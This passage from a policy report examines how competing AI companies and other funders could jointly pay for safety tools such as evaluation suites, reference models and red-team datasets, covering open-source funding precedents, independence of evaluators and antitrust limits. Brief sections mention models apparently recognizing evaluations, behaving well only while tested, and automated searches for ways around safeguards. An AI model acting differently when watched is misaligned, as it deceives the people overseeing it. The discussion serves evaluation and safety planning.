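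The initiative did less well with upkeep elsewhere. In Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*, Nicko van Someren, who worked for the initiative, said that it did pay for maintenance but would rather fund work of lasting value than "preserving the status quo." It had identified more than 170 projects that might be at risk and did not have enough money for the work needed. It had funded both NTP and its hostile offshoot, NTPsec, but renewed neither grant for 2017, though both projects were still short of money and staff. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) succeeded the initiative in August 2020, according to the foundation's Wikipedia article.

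### Companies and governments that pay regularly

The Log4j vulnerability led to a White House meeting in early 2022, after which OpenSSF published a plan that called for about $150 million over two years. Cybersecurity Dive reports that generative AI then distracted the technology companies paying for the work, and that a change of administration ended the government's efforts to keep them committed. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $663,248 in grants to 14 technical projects, an average of about $47,000 each.

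In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced a further $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF manages the money together with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for security audits and places experts in important open-source communities. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns Google DeepMind, so the seven donors are five independent companies. Although they compete fiercely, they jointly funded a public good. It probably helped that they all build on the same open-source code and that none sells it as its main product.

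The sum is modest for the number of projects that need help. GitHub has its own program that pays maintainers to improve security, and *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that it gave $1.38 million to 138 projects, or $10,000 each. At that rate, $12.5 million would fund 1,250 projects once. GitHub also lists results, including 191 newly documented vulnerabilities and more than 600 leaked passwords and keys that maintainers dealt with. It doesn't compare these projects with others that received nothing, but tying payment to specific security work at least makes it possible to check that the work was done.

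Germany pays for some open source maintenance with taxes. Its government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 and later turned it into the Sovereign Tech Agency, which contracts with maintainers for work on software that the public depends on. By the end of 2024 it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects, including Log4j. Taxation keeps Germans from free riding on one another, but every other country can still use the software without contributing. Politicians can also cut the agency's budget.

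Sentry, a software company, launched the Open Source Pledge in 2024. Companies that join promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each software developer they employ, and to publish what they paid. This promise holds whatever other companies do, unlike a pledge in an assurance contract. The scheme relies on publicity, so it works best on companies that want to impress developers. Each company chooses which maintainers to pay, so no project is guaranteed enough to employ somebody.

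Small donations still reach many projects. Nickolls (2026) says in *Repurposing Stranded Funds in Support of Critical Open Source Infrastructure* that Open Source Collective, which holds money for open-source projects, moves more than $20 million a year for over 2,600 of them. That averages less than $8,000 per project, far below a salary.

### Quadratic funding

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, which objected to Tabarrok's reliance on a single threshold, proposed an alternative called quadratic funding. A patron provides a pool of money to match small gifts, and the match depends more on how many people give than on how much. If people give a project the sums c₁, c₂ and so on, the formula is:

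Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The match is this total minus what people gave. The table shows three ways for a project to collect $100.

| Gifts | Total funding | Match from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Four people give $25 each | $400 | $300 |
| One hundred people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The formula gives each person a stronger reason to contribute, since every gift adds to the project's total even if it isn't pivotal. In the last row, the hundredth person's dollar raises that total by $199.

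Pools are rarely large enough to pay these matches in full, so organizers usually shrink them all in proportion. If the pool can cover only a tenth of the total, the hundredth dollar brings its project about $21, and nearly $20 of that comes out of other projects' matches.

Gitcoin, the best-known platform for quadratic funding, has distributed more than $50 million since 2019, largely to projects connected with Ethereum. Fake accounts became a serious problem because the formula rewards donors who split their money among several accounts. Someone who gives $100 from one account attracts no match, but giving $1 from each of 100 accounts would attract $9,900. Even if the pool covered only a tenth of that, the project would gain $990. In 2022, Gitcoin began asking donors for evidence that they are real, separate people. Such checks make fraud harder but also deter some honest donors, and they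 cannot stop real people from agreeing to support one another's projects.

Quadratic funding also requires maintainers to campaign repeatedly. Romanutti says its results depend on the size of the matching pool and on how much attention a round attracts. In 2026, OONI, which measures internet censorship, joined ten like-minded projects in a quadratic funding campaign after their field lost much of its US government support. Their income still depended on a patron to supply the matching pool.

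### Whether funded projects are more secure

The OpenSSL evidence covers one project at an unusual moment. DFRLab's *O$$ Security*, a 2024 study from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, looked for a general pattern. It examined the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two large collections, one for the programming language Python and the other, called npm, for JavaScript.

The researchers used an automated tool to find out whether each project had any of six kinds of funding. They rated each project's security practices from zero to ten with OpenSSF's Scorecard, which checks, for example, whether a project tests changes automatically and fixes known vulnerabilities. They then compared the scores of funded and unfunded projects.

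Asked whether more money brings better security, the researchers answered "kind of." Python projects funded through Open Collective, the company Tidelift or GitHub's sponsorship program for organizations scored higher by about one point or more. For npm projects, only Open Collective and GitHub's program for organizations were associated with better overall scores. Sponsorship of individual developers seemed to make little difference. Projects with several kinds of funding scored higher still, starting at two kinds for Python and three for npm.

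The study acknowledges that causation could run the other way, because a well-run project finds it easier to attract donors. It recorded whether a project had each kind of funding but not how much, so $50 and $50,000 would have counted the same. Scorecard also measures a project's habits rather than its safety. An expensive audit would not raise a project's score, while Jia Tan's frequent changes would have made xz look better maintained.

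In a smaller study, Tidelift, which pays maintainers with money from companies, followed 26 projects for 20 months while paying them to improve their Scorecard results. Their scores rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed level or fell. But 55% of the maintainers said they were neutral about continuing the work without payment or unlikely to do so, which suggests that a single payment may not buy a lasting improvement. Tidelift was assessing its own program, and DFRLab found the study's method unclear.

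### Thresholds and yearly costs

Apart from the dispute over libp2p, most of the trouble in these cases was with upkeep. OpenSSL, Log4j and xz already worked and had enormous numbers of users, but they lacked somebody with the time to review changes, answer reports and share the work year after year. The campaign to buy Blender's source code could stop once it had raised €100,000, whereas OpenSSL needs maintenance indefinitely.

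Funders make this worse because they now tend to prefer well-defined technical work with milestones. OpenRefine, a free tool for cleaning up messy data, needs $140,000 to $160,000 a year to keep one general-purpose developer, according to its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026). The project thinks donors are increasingly unlikely to pay for the post. Threshold contracts are also easiest to write for the well-defined work that donors already prefer.

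An assurance contract could be repeated every year to pay for upkeep. A full salary is a natural threshold, since few people will leave a job for half of one. Yearly payments can also work without a threshold, as they did for Varnish, a program that speeds up websites. Vinyl Cache reports that sponsors paid about €90,000 a year, enough to keep its main developer working on it, although he was still looking for sponsors to fund 800 hours.

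A campaign that has to be renewed every year can fail at each renewal. If it has a 90% chance of success each year, independently of the other years, it has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. At the 67% success rate of the students who received early bonuses, that chance is about 14%. A single failure can do lasting harm, because a maintainer who takes another job may not come back. In practice the years would not be independent, because contributors who saw one campaign succeed might trust the next, or might conclude that others would pay without them.

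Renewal also makes it harder to convince contributors that the work will stop if pledges fall short of the threshold, especially when a tool's maintainers are devoted to it. Marquess described Henson as someone who turned down paid work because he refused to neglect OpenSSL, and a company that knows this has little reason to pledge. Shipyard did stop, but other people were ready to take over.

Contributors could instead commit to several years at once. Inspect Evals needed about £360,000 a year for staff in 2025, so five years would cost £1.8 million, or £450,000 from each of four labs. The labs could pay in yearly installments under a contract that bound them all from the start. The companies that responded to Heartbleed made a three-year commitment, though without a threshold.

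An endowment invests a large sum and spends only the return, which turns upkeep into a single payment that an assurance contract could collect. If an endowment can safely spend 4% a year, Inspect Evals would need £9 million, and OpenRefine about $3.75 million for its one developer. Few donors want to tie up 25 times a project's yearly cost, and those who do can't withdraw if the work is poor. Permanent funding also suits OpenSSL better than most AI tests, which may become too easy within a few years. A five-year contract looks like the better compromise for an evaluation suite.

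Neither arrangement helps with users who have never thought about paying. Companies ignored OpenSSL until Heartbleed and gave Log4j little attention until 2021. There is little sign that they were only waiting for a guarantee that others would contribute too. If an organizer had proposed a contract in 2013, few companies would probably have signed, and a year later the money came without one. The best time to ask for commitments lasting several years may be soon after an accident, since OpenSSF's experience suggests that attention fades quickly.

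The cost of upkeep is also becoming harder to predict. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reported in October 2026 that 59% of maintainers were receiving more contributions since the rise of generative AI. They estimated that a quarter of proposed changes were low-quality AI output, rising to 31% in large projects, and someone has to read these changes before rejecting them. AI tools also find real flaws faster than volunteers can deal with them. When the Linux Foundation announced its $12.5 million in grants, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that grants alone would not solve this problem and that maintainers needed help sorting and processing the reports.

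AI helps maintainers too. The same survey found productivity gains of up to 50% across all kinds of development work, so the yearly cost might rise or fall. An organizer who fixes a threshold for five years could easily set it wrong. The contract could let the price rise within a stated limit if the workload grew, but each lab would then pledge without knowing the total cost.

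## Joint funds run by competing AI companies

The companies that paid to repair OpenSSL, and later gave to Alpha-Omega, were protecting software they all depend on. Sharing the cost of AI safety tests is more awkward, because the tests can embarrass the companies that pay for them. AI companies have still shared that cost, but no published terms make one company's payment depend on another's.

### The AI Safety Fund

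Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. That October they set up the AI Safety Fund with two foundations and two wealthy donors, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitments at over $10 million, mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the total as $12 million.

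By coincidence, the four-lab example also has four companies and a price of $12 million. But philanthropists paid part of the real sum, and neither document gives any company's share or mentions a threshold or a refund.

The companies may have reassured one another in private. All four had signed voluntary commitments at the White House earlier that year, and the Forum presented the fund as a way of keeping one of those commitments. They announced their contributions together, so none had to go first. Four companies that talk regularly can get much of the benefit of an assurance contract by coordinating like this, though none is bound to pay.

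The fund has made two rounds of grants, giving $4 million to 12 recipients in the first and more than $5.2 million to 11 in the second, in late 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that over 100 applicants competed for the second round, which had opened about a year earlier. The 23 grants total about 40% of what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October 2026.

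One early grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. The Forum restricts access because the material is sensitive. The four companies therefore helped fund a tool that their rivals' safety teams can use for free.

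Less than $3 million of the AI Safety Fund's $12 million remains, before administrative costs. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remaining money will go to narrow research projects and mentions no plan to raise more.

The fund has also lost its outside manager. The Meridian Institute, a different organization from Meridian Labs, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Forum, whose board includes representatives of the member companies, then took over. The organizer of a long contract would need to name a successor to the manager in advance, or the contributors could end up controlling the money themselves.

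### Paying through membership

AI companies also pay for shared work through regular fees. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, each member must promise at least three years of financial support. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, when six companies had seats on its board. If they paid equally, each gave about $500,000, roughly the cost of a year's staffing for Inspect Evals in 2025. However, a lab gets a board seat for paying the Forum, whereas funding Inspect Evals would give it no benefit that its rivals didn't also get.

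MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, charges fixed dues. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, before an increase in June 2025 a company with at least 500 employees paid $90,000 to join and $90,000 a year. Smaller companies paid $18,000 for each, and academics paid nothing. Members can vote and submit results to the consortium's benchmarks, which include tests of hardware speed. A company with a fast chip therefore has a reason to pay whether or not its competitors do.

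The consortium's safety benchmark offers less private reward because anyone can join the group that develops it. In 2024, MLCommons named Google, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm as the initial funders of version 1.0. It listed ten companies as the group's first participants, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but did not name those three as funders.

More than 50 organizations contributed to the work, and an engineer's time can be worth more than a modest check, so those that didn't help fund it weren't necessarily free riding. Three of the five funders are best known for chips. They gain if safety tests make customers more comfortable buying AI, and a chatbot that scored poorly would usually be another company's product.

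Google called AI safety a collective-action problem in *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (Sinha and Croak, 2023) and said companies would have to provide money, data and engineers. It promised all three. It said it was joining other companies in funding the testing platform, but did not make its contribution conditional on theirs.

An organizer could easily add a threshold to fee schedules like these. AAIF, the Linux Foundation's body for AI agents, has eight places for top members and charges $350,000 or $370,000 for each. Filling all eight would bring in $2.8 million to $3 million. A similar body for safety tools could sign up members at a published price and send no invoices until, say, five had joined.

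### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organization to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

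*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The planned authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that funding for the planned body would need to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry. The companies have not published its funding terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether one company's payment would depend on the others'.

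The plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and charges them fees. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, so they cannot avoid the fees by staying out. Unless Congress passed a similar law, an AI developer could stay out of the Standards Authority and still follow its published standards, or advertise that it did, while its rivals paid to write them.

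Some developers may also object to the body itself. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A company that thinks the standards will favor its competitors is an honest holdout, so the promise of a refund would not change its mind.

### Pledges and levies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a larger pool, the AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or between $10 million and $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund.

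The proposal sets a rate but no threshold. If five companies together spent $300 billion on AI, the fund would collect $150 million.

| Company's spending on AI | Contribution at 0.05% | Share of total spending still covered if it alone stays out |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | 67% |
| $80 billion | $40 million | 73% |
| $60 billion | $30 million | 80% |
| $40 billion | $20 million | 87% |
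| $20 billion | $10 million | 93% |

With no threshold, the largest company could save $50 million by staying out, and the fund would still have $100 million. The organizer could instead require contributions only once companies with at least 80% of the spending had signed. The fund would then fail if either of the two largest companies stayed out, but it could still go ahead without the third-largest or without the two smallest. Similarly, the Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, with at least 55% of global emissions, had joined.

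Assessments are partly excludable, so the fund could also discourage free riding by declining to assess companies that do not contribute. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that pass a credible assessment, and that stronger liability laws would give developers more reason to want one. A fund for an open evaluation suite could not withhold the suite's benefits from non-contributors in a comparable way.

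In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers couldn't shop around for a friendly auditor. Companies would choose whether to join and pay a fee, so the clearinghouse would have to offer them something they wanted, such as a more believable result, and developers with a lot to hide would have the least reason to join.

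A compulsory levy would solve that problem. Companies could not free ride, and nobody would need to guess their valuations or worry that a patron might rescue a failed campaign. It would also bring in money every year, which suits upkeep. And a company that received a bad assessment could not retaliate by stopping its payments.

But a levy removes a useful check on whether a tool is worth building. If four well-informed labs all refuse to pay $3 million for an evaluation suite, it may not be worth building, and under an assurance contract it would not get built. Under a levy, officials would have to decide which tools were worth having, and might keep paying for tests that had become too easy. Foreign developers could also free ride on a national levy, as they do on Germany's spending on open source.

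The political obstacles to a levy are even greater. An administration that would not back federal oversight of a standards body seems unlikely to support a new charge on the same companies. A threshold contract needs no legislation, so organizers could try one now. If it worked, lawmakers would have a better idea of what a levy should fund.

### Whether shared money buys independence

Koivula and Tlaie want to pool money mainly to keep assessors independent, rather than to prevent free riding. They compare AI assessors with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and did not act on signs of fraud. With a pool, no assessor would have to please a particular client. In a fund with four contributors, for example, each would supply a quarter of the money and none would choose who tested its models.

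Pooling does less to counter interests that the contributors share. All four labs might prefer a test that none of them is likely to fail. Competition works against this preference because each lab would also like a test that its rivals would fail, but a lab can rarely be sure that its own models would pass such a test.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, set out its own terms in September 2026. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies. It has five conditions:

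- **Independence:** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
- **Variety:** Each company should admit several organizations and let them disagree publicly.
- **Openness:** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings, with limited redactions.
- **Protection:** Evaluators should not face retaliation for unflattering conclusions, and should be confident that their funding will continue.
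- **Access:** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see.

These conditions allow a company to pay its evaluators. An assurance contract could satisfy the rule on payment, because the money depends on how many companies sign and not on the test results. Yearly renewal would weaken this protection, because a lab that disliked its results could decline to sign again. If the contract required all four labs to sign, that refusal would also end the funding from the other three.

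So the rule that best prevents free riding also gives each contributor the most power over the organizer. A five-year contract would limit that power because no lab could withdraw after a bad result. It would also help with upkeep.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for environmental inspectors through a charity.

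A second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), discusses gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard for evaluations. AEF-1 covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently did or are about to. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, but the AEF-1 checklist still correctly recorded no simultaneous employment.

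AEF-1 also does not explicitly forbid an AI company from controlling an evaluator that tests another AI company. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

These examples show ties, not biased results, and METR itself disclosed the job talks. Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends partly on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the arrangement. By that standard, a pool would help with the Goodfire problem if no single rival supplied much of the money, but it would not address job offers or the labs' control over access to their models.

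Conflicts of interest matter somewhat less for an open tool than for an audit. Anyone can read a published test and point out that it is too easy, whereas outsiders cannot easily check an auditor's judgment about confidential evidence. Public scrutiny is a weaker safeguard if the organizer hides some of the questions, as MLCommons planned to do with part of its safety benchmark.

### Six companies and their auditors

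The labs moved toward external audits in December 2026, but without a common fund. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. Each is also to form an internal safety-monitoring team and publish a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January.

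The agreement is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. The shared deadline for hiring auditors gives each company some assurance that its rivals will bear a similar cost, but a company that meets the deadline gets no refund if the others miss it. Each company is also hiring its own auditor, an arrangement that Koivula and Tlaie wanted to replace with a pool.

The companies had made the underlying commitments in a September accord with the White House. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in that accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it could benefit from stricter rules.

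The agreement might still help a campaign for open tools, because the auditors will need test suites too. An organizer could ask the auditors to contribute along with the labs.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or agree to limit output. It generally allows them to share the cost of research, particularly if none of them would have produced the result alone.

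The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research ventures extra protection from antitrust lawsuits. A court must weigh a venture's effects on competition before finding it illegal, and cannot condemn it automatically. If the companies notify the government about the venture, a private plaintiff can collect only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual three times its losses.

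MLCommons uses this protection. To keep the limit on damages, it reported changes in its membership in February 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. The four labs could probably register a joint evaluation suite in the same way.

Companies that register can still face antitrust claims, and registration covers only what they have disclosed. The act does not protect them if they exchange information about prices, costs or marketing that the project does not need. The labs should therefore send sealed pledges to the organizer instead of discussing their budgets with one another. A fixed price also limits what they disclose. A lab that pledges $3 million reveals only that it thinks the suite is worth at least that much, whereas anyone who saw an invoice for 0.05% of a lab's AI spending could calculate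 that spending. Koivula and Tlaie expect an independent administrator to ease antitrust concerns.

The contract should also be limited to paying for the tool. If the labs promised one another not to release models that failed the tests, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell, which is much riskier than sharing the cost of a tool. The Standards Authority may face this issue because it plans to set standards for pre-release testing.

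Excluding competitors is another danger. MLCommons admits any organization on equal terms, and an organizer could likewise let any developer pledge at the published price. Cohere would have less reason to complain about a suite it could help pay for or download for free.

Contributors need to believe that if the campaign fails, there will be no suite. The labs could make this more believable by promising one another not to build their own versions after a failure, but that would restrict their independent research, and the 1993 act generally does not protect such agreements. The organizer can promise to abandon its own project, but it should not ask the labs to abandon theirs.

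## How well a threshold contract fits each kind of safety tool

A threshold contract works only for a suitable tool, however good its terms are. The tool needs a clear size and price, so that contributors can see why a smaller sum won't do. A few organizations must benefit enough to pay large shares, because thousands of small donors are hard to coordinate. Contributors must be able to check what they receive. The tool has to stay useful for much longer than it takes to fund and build. The organizer must also be able to publish it safely, or it will not be a public good.

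| Condition | Evaluation suite | Reference model | Red-team dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear size and price | The organizer has to choose a size | Yes | The organizer has to choose a size |
| A few large beneficiaries | Yes, labs and their auditors | No, mostly universities | Yes, but each lab mainly wants attacks on its own models |
| Delivery that contributors can check | Yes, with expert reviewers | Yes | Yes |
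| Long useful life | Only with regular new tests | Several years for some research | Often not |
| Safe open release | Usually, but publication spoils the questions | Yes, at current sizes | Often not |

### How evaluation suites wear out

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks mentioned earlier, was a leading benchmark for 18 months. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model has to fix each bug, and hidden automatic tests check whether the fix works.

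OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leakage as one reason. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. In one case, Google's model did so given only the task's ID number. The bug reports and fixes were public before anyone made them into a benchmark, so hiding the benchmark would not have prevented the leak.

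The other reason was errors in the tasks. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs that the task did not describe. That makes at least 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even though three reviewers had approved each task before publication. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "flawed," had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

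OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Contributors to a new suite therefore should not rely on the reputation of whoever builds or recommends it.

Private benchmark questions also become too easy over time, as FrontierMath shows. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In December 2024, o3 led with 25%. By June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. The rise probably reflects better mathematical ability rather than leaked answers, because Claude is Anthropic's model and OpenAI is the only lab with access to the solutions.

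Keeping the problems private did not prevent errors either. The June 2026 version of FrontierMath corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, which together made up 42% of the original set. Every model's score rose as a result, so part of the improvement since 2024 came from these changes.

Tests of a model's behavior may stay useful longer than tests of its ability. If every current model passes a test for deception, the test can still catch a later model that fails. But leaking a behavior test does more harm than leaking an ability test, because a model that recognizes the test might behave well only while taking it. Models already seem to recognize some tests without a leak. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. In the pre-release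 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model had apparently recognized an evaluation without mentioning it.

### Private tests and who can use them

After the SWE-bench audit, OpenAI advised developers to write new tests privately and protect published ones with passwords. Developers can also put a canary string in each file, a distinctive line of text that helps AI companies find the file and remove it from their training data. This works only if the companies look for the string.

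Keeping tests private turns part of the suite into a club good, since someone has to decide who may use them. This makes the suite easier to fund, because a lab that does not pay can lose access, but less useful to everyone else. Researchers cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, and a safety test that covers only the companies that paid for it provides no information about the others.

An organizer can limit these drawbacks by dividing the suite. The software and half the tests could be public, while an independent custodian could keep the other half private and use it to test any developer's models. Netan Mangal's Manifund proposal for testing open-weight models includes a similar split. Mangal names contamination as the main risk and plans to publish the difference between each model's public and private scores. A model that does much better on the public tests was probably trained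 on them.

Private tests can still leak, because the custodian has to send the questions to a lab's servers to test a model that runs there, and the lab could store them. In its reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI pointed out that labs benefit greatly from tests their models have not seen. That gives researchers at a lab a reason to protect the questions, but marketing staff may care more about a high score. The labs should promise in writing not to keep the questions or train on them.

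Contributors also need a way to tell whether the tests measure what the organizer promised. Automatic checks are not enough. When METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic grading, the maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes any audit results, the tests' unstated requirements, leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. A contract could require the same documents from the organizer. Outside reviewers may also become easier to find. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions a new initiative at Epoch AI to audit benchmarks. However, OpenAI's business with Epoch AI might rule Epoch out as a reviewer for a suite that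 OpenAI helped fund.

### Reference models and the moving frontier

A reference model suits a threshold contract well because most of its cost is one large computing bill. Delivery is easy to check, since anyone can download the weights, data and checkpoints and repeat the reported tests. Publishing one also adds little danger as long as more capable open-weight models are available.

But the model will be behind the frontier from the start. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. If a reference model stays unchanged for two years, its lag grows by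 two years.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged the most capable models by an average of four months since January 2026, using its own index of model capability. The gap may be wider on questions that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Most of these open-weight models are released without the training data and checkpoints that a reference model needs. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest open-weight models, and is probably further behind.

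How much this matters depends on the research. Pythia, released in 2023, was still useful in 2026 for studying the order in which models acquire skills. But a small or old model may not show the behavior that worries safety researchers now. For example, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

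Lindsey's post also shows how quickly demand can change. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how models work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model does not put into words and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If a reference model took nine months to fund and train, half of Anthropic's 18-month window would pass before anyone could use it.

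Labs can also try new tools on existing open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their translation method for several popular ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers and demonstrate it on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. A full reference model would be more useful for tracing unwanted behavior back to training, which Lindsey's team wants to do. But Anthropic has the data and checkpoints for its own models, so it has little need to buy another set.

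University researchers need a reference model most but have the least money. Ai2 already gives them several with help from public grants. A group of universities might still use a contract to pay for a model that Ai2 does not plan to make, and a refund would matter more to them than to an AI lab.

Funders might do better to buy several small models than one large one. Much early interpretability research relied on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers drew the wrong lesson from this about networks in general, and that the confusion came mainly from InceptionV1's design and from weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this explanation a working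 hypothesis, but it illustrates the danger of an entire field studying the same model.

### Red-team data and the danger of publishing it

A large lab can produce much of its own red-team data. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around Anthropic's safeguards. The goal was for it to match or exceed what the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's reward programs could find together. Anthropic compared the two on its safeguards against biological weapons and declared the goal complete in October 2026. A lab with such a system has less reason to help pay for a shared dataset.

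Contributors could easily check delivery by repeating a sample of the attacks. But many attacks stop working once a developer fixes the weakness, and publishing them earlier helps attackers. Even after a fix, copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded remain exposed, because the developer can't update them.

Publishing security fixes for ordinary software carries a similar risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes an October 2026 report in which an open-weight model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A dataset of successful attacks can reveal more to attackers than a fix does.

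Restricting access to the attacks reduces the danger but changes who will pay. A lab that receives only the attacks on its own models is buying a private service and can pay for it alone. Governments may want the whole collection for security reasons. Small developers with no red team would gain most from an open dataset, but they would lose access. Labs may prefer that nobody publishes the attacks, because outsiders could use them to embarrass the companies.

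Delaying publication could solve part of this problem. Contributors would receive the attacks first and have, say, 90 days to fix the weaknesses before the organizer published the data. The delay would protect users, and early access would give labs a reason to contribute. Blender's donors got a similar benefit when they received the source code a week early. The organizer would need to set the publication date before collecting pledges, since contributors would be tempted to ask for more time. A delay would not help with instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, because those should stay private permanently.

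### An illustrative contract for an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is the best candidate of the three, because a few rich companies need it and the price can include new tests. The illustrative contract below keeps the price and the four labs from the earlier example and adds the missing terms, with invented sums and dates.

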